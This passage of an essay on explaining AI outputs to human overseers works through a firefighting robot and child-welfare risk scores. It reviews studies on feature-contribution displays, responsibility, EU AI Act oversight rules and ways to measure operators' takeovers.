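| | Minutes or more | Consider showing both kinds of explanation | Experiments with games and driving, none with moral decisions |
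| | It varies from case to case | Show a short version with details on request | Neither |
| Which moral reasons are not outcomes? | Rights, promises, duties or fairness | Give them their own line | Argument |

Some moral reasons should decide whether the agent takes part at all. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask designers to define a "moral operational design domain", the situations in which a system ought to operate and not just those in which it can. The firefighting robot can rate a rescue even when the only available firefighter has refused to go, but none of its features represents the refusal. A brigade could leave the decision on all such rescues to the officer, whatever the robot's rating.

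### A live rescue

Suppose the more autonomous robot keeps the rescue decision rated 4.49, and fallen iron blocks the corridor, as in fire B. The officer is supervising, so she first needs to know what the robot will do if she doesn't intervene. The display could start with "The robot will hold the crew back in 20 seconds unless you take over" and then list the main consequences. The numbers are invented, as before.

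| | Send the crew in | Hold the crew back |
|---|---|---|
| Victim survives | 15% | 10% |
| Both firefighters die | 10% (range 5 to 15%) | 0% |
| Duties and rights | One firefighter has refused to go | The officer has promised the victim that help will come |

In fire B, sending the crew in reduces expected deaths only if the risk to the crew is below 2.5 per cent, half the victim's gain in chance of survival. The whole range from 5 to 15 per cent is above that limit, so holding the crew back means fewer expected deaths even if the forecast is rather inaccurate.

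Now suppose the victim's chance of survival with a crew could be from 15 to 40 per cent. The gain is then between five and 30 points, and the limit is between 2.5 and 15 per cent. This overlaps with the range for the crew's risk, so the forecast can't determine which option would lead to fewer deaths. The display should say so, because the officer could otherwise treat a guess as a calculation. In either case, she may have good reason to give weight to the refusal or the promise.

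The display has no feature bars, because she has only 20 seconds. It should still include the temperature, the time left and the distance to the fire source, as the displays in the firefighting experiment did. If she knows the temperature reading is wrong, she can take over without working out how much it contributed to the rating. The bars would be more useful in the debriefing, when the brigade can ask whether the robot should have kept the decision.

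Some of the thinking can also happen before the fire. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) argue that people who instruct a machine in advance and cannot intervene later have meaningful control only if they correctly anticipated the morally important features of the situation. In their example, someone plans a drone's route to avoid the sacred buildings in a village but does not foresee a funeral procession. An officer could set a maximum risk to the crew before her shift, after seeing how the robot would apply it in simulated fires. She would still need the power to override that limit, since a real fire may have features she did not anticipate.

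### A child-welfare referral

In the United States, people who suspect that a child is being abused or neglected can report it to a hotline, and social workers decide which reports to investigate. If they miss a real case, the child may continue to suffer or die. A needless investigation can cause a family lasting distress and damage the parents' reputation and work. Some agencies give the workers a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be removed from home within two years, but the workers make every decision themselves.

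Since they are deciding, the first table suggests showing them consequences. But the score predicts a later decision by the child-protection system, not the consequences of investigating or not investigating, and a high risk of removal does not mean that an investigation would help. Suppose the risk of serious harm to one child is 30 per cent without an investigation and 28 per cent with one, while for another child it is 12 per cent without and 4 per cent with. The first child is in more danger, but investigating reduces the second child's risk by four times as much. To show these consequences, an agency would need good estimates of both risks for each child, but it only observes what happens after the choice it made.

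Under this procedure, feature contributions are the better choice here because the forecasts are so poor and there are several minutes for each case. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed a feature-contribution display with social workers in Colorado. They first observed 19 workers in three teams reviewing old referrals with only the model's score to help them. The teams tended to ignore the score when they disagreed with it, and one team said it wished it knew how the model had arrived at the score.

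The researchers then designed several displays, and 13 of the workers tried them on real case descriptions with artificial data. The workers found the feature contributions helpful in 91.8 per cent of 73 case analyses. They found a display of past cases with the same score helpful in 20.5 per cent, and a tool for testing changes to the features helpful in 16.4 per cent. The researchers did not measure whether any of the displays improved the workers' decisions.

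Zytek and colleagues also judged that unclear consequences were not a problem in this field, because the workers were trained to understand what their decisions could lead to. This counts against giving experts a list of consequences they already know. However, a worker who knows that investigations distress families can still overlook this when busy, and the study did not test a consequence list.

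The display needed several corrections before it was usable:

- The model used more than 400 features, so the final version showed only the ten with the largest contributions unless the user asked for more.
- The model recorded a child's age both as a number and in bands, and the bars could seem to contradict each other. The researchers added these contributions together.
- The workers might have read a "positive contribution" as good news, so the display called features that raised the score "risk factors" and those that lowered it "protective factors".

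When the workers thought the model was wrong about a case, they tended to disregard it altogether, and they did not use the bars to correct its reasoning. The most common reason they gave for trusting it was that the score matched their intuition, which suggests that a bar chart may reassure people more often than it makes them reconsider.

Later trials tested the effect of access to the scores in real use, but did not compare ways of explaining them. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in one county with a sample of 4,681. When teams could consult the score, children later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the share of families investigated stayed the same. The teams' notes suggest that they paid more attention to information the score lacked, such as a recent change in the family, and they did not simply investigate the children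 with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers using the score did better than the score would have done alone.

This suggests that a prediction can improve moral decisions without a detailed explanation, at least when workers know roughly what data it uses. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and children had fewer later maltreatment referrals. In Grimon and Mills's trial, by contrast, services for high-scoring children did not increase, so similar scores can affect decisions differently.

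People may also barely use a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 referrals in Douglas County, Colorado, where some teams could see a score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and the researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. Even the highest score meant only a 35 per cent chance of removal.

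When the workers disagreed with a score, they often said that the model gave too much weight to a family's history and used too little information about its present situation. Feature bars could make this objection more precise. If the bars showed that most of a high score came from reports made ten years ago, a worker could explain why she was giving the score less weight. None of these trials tested whether the bars help in this way.

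A reasonable display for referrals would show the score and explain it in plain words, list the main risk and protective factors side by side, and include a reminder that the score does not account for today's allegation. A separate line could give reasons other than outcomes, such as whether the allegation gives the agency legal grounds to intervene in the family.

The agency also has to decide who should not see the score. Allegheny County DHS (2024) in Pennsylvania states that investigators and caseworkers never see it once the agency has decided to investigate. This prevents a high score from influencing what an investigator finds in the home.

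Checking for bias requires a separate audit, because the feature-contribution bars for one family cannot show whether Black families get higher scores than white families in equal danger. Grimon and Mills found smaller gaps in harm between groups when teams had the score, but the reductions were not statistically significant, and only 4 per cent of the sample were Black children. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. An agency would still have to check its own model and its workers' decisions.

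### Evidence and reasons instead of recommendations

Both cases leave open whether the machine should recommend anything. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that decision aids should not lead with a recommendation. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the person considers the options and the machine supplies evidence for and against each one. For a referral, the evidence for investigating might include two earlier confirmed reports, and the evidence against might be that the alleged abuser has moved away.

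Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of evaluative AI in *Towards the New XAI*. People made more accurate decisions with it than with a recommendation and relied less on the machine, but were also slightly more likely to reject correct help. The task was not a moral one, so the result only indirectly supports using evaluative AI in child welfare or firefighting.

Evaluative AI suits the referral better than the rescue, because the referral team has several minutes to compare evidence. It also suits decisions left to the officer, since a recommendation without reasons can sway people as much as one with good reasons. But when the robot makes the decision, the officer has to know what it is going to do, even if this influences her. Otherwise she can't tell whether taking over would change anything.

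Baum and colleagues favour explanations that state the agent's reasons. A reason here is a consideration that counts in favour of an output. A person can accept it, reject it or weigh it against information the agent lacks. For example, a worker who reads "The score is high because the child has been in foster care twice" can ask whether this matters now that the child lives with a grandmother.

Some features that influence a model's score are not good reasons for a decision. One worker in Zytek and colleagues' study noticed that missing dates of birth for two parents lowered the score and could not imagine why this would protect a child. The bar for that feature accurately showed its influence on the model, but the missing dates were not a good reason to leave the family alone. If a program turned the bars into sensible-sounding reasons and left this one out, the explanation would be easier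 to accept but would hide a possible fault.

A faithful explanation of the firefighting robot's allocation would only compare a rating with a limit: "The robot kept this decision because its rating of 4.49 is below the limit of 5.0." The case for explanations that give reasons is mainly philosophical, and it is strongest when a person has time to disagree.

### Responsibility without power

An explanation can make people feel responsible for something they cannot change. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame when the system fails, even if she had little control over it, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

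*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people in all. Participants considered a harmful mistake by a two-member team at a bank, such as discrimination against loan applicants, without learning which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, they assigned 7 to 14 more points of responsibility to a person whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was human, even when they imagined being that person themselves. The results suggest that they did so because they saw the AI as less autonomous.

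The studies used imagined cases about teammates, not supervisors, and the researchers did not preregister them. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a high responsibility rating as proof that a display works. An officer might accept responsibility simply because their teammate is a robot.

A consequence explanation can make the officer easier to blame without giving her any more control. Suppose the robot acts ten seconds after displaying its allocation, but she needs eight seconds to read the consequences and another fifteen to decide. She cannot make a considered decision in time, but if the victim dies, the log will still record that she received a warning and did nothing.

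Devitt argues that people are blameworthy only if they understand the situation, can intervene and have real freedom to decide. She expects that society will often punish operators even when they don't meet these conditions, and warns that operators may suffer psychological harm from taking part in decisions they could not properly influence. A brigade should therefore test whether officers have the time, information and authority to act on a consequence explanation before adding one.

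If they don't, a better text won't help. The brigade could make the robot wait longer, have each officer supervise fewer robots, or let the officer make the decision from the start. The brigade should also show the likely consequences of a ten-second limit to whoever sets it, since that person can change it. The log should record how long the officer had to respond as well as what was on her screen.

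### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An override button would be unlikely to meet these requirements if overseers had no time to use it. The Act does not require either feature-contribution or consequence explanations.

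Under Article 86, a person affected by an organisation's decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. It applies when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Feature contributions could form part of the explanation, but a list of possible consequences would not explain why the organisation decided as it did.

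The high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU laws. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a separate chapter, so an organisation should check the consolidated text before assuming that it does.

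The two cases also may not count as high-risk. Annex III includes systems that dispatch firefighters or prioritise their dispatch, but it does not clearly cover a robot that allocates decisions inside a burning building. It does not name child-protection screening, although a European agency's tool might fall under the entry on access to essential public services. The American counties described above are outside these rules.

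### What to measure before deployment

A brigade or agency should test an explanation with the people who will use it, whatever the law requires. Verhagen suggests measuring an operator's hit rate (the share of needed takeovers that the operator made) and true discovery rate (the share of the operator's takeovers that were needed).

Suppose a robot keeps 200 decisions in a test, and a panel of experienced officers had agreed beforehand that a person should make 50 of them.

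| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right takeovers | 15 | 25 |
| Needless takeovers | 5 | 15 |
| Missed takeovers | 35 | 25 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 50% |
| True discovery rate | 75% | 62.5% |

Each display leads to 40 errors. Display B is better if a missed takeover is worse than a needless one, which is likely when lives are at stake. But it gives the officer twice as many decisions to make. The brigade should decide how to weigh these errors before it sees the results.

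Testers can also deliberately include wrong ratings and check whether people override them more often than correct ones. Chouldechova (2022) studied this question in child-maltreatment screening, using a technical fault that had caused the tool to display wrong scores. A simulation can test this without putting any child at risk.

A person can be right to take over from the AI and still decide badly, so decision quality needs its own measure. In a simulated fire, researchers can compare the officer's choices with the panel's and count how often she breaks safety guidelines, for example by sending a crew into a building hot enough for substances inside to ignite by themselves. In child welfare, Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which are more independent evidence of harm than the agency's own decisions to remove children. An agency should report such results separately for each group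 of families.

To measure workload, testers can record how long people take to read each display, how many messages they miss and how well they keep track of the other decisions. The test should include the busiest conditions the brigade expects, because a display that works with one victim may fail with six.

To measure moral awareness, testers can pause the task, ask an open question about what matters in the decision, and score the answers. Devitt also proposes adding questions about responsibility to interviews in which people reconstruct a difficult decision. Those questions could reveal, for example, that an officer felt answerable for the victim but believed she had no real chance to intervene.

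The test should include a group that sees only the basic information, since the score alone seems to have helped the social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial. It should also run long enough to find out whether officers still read the consequences after seeing fifty similar ones.
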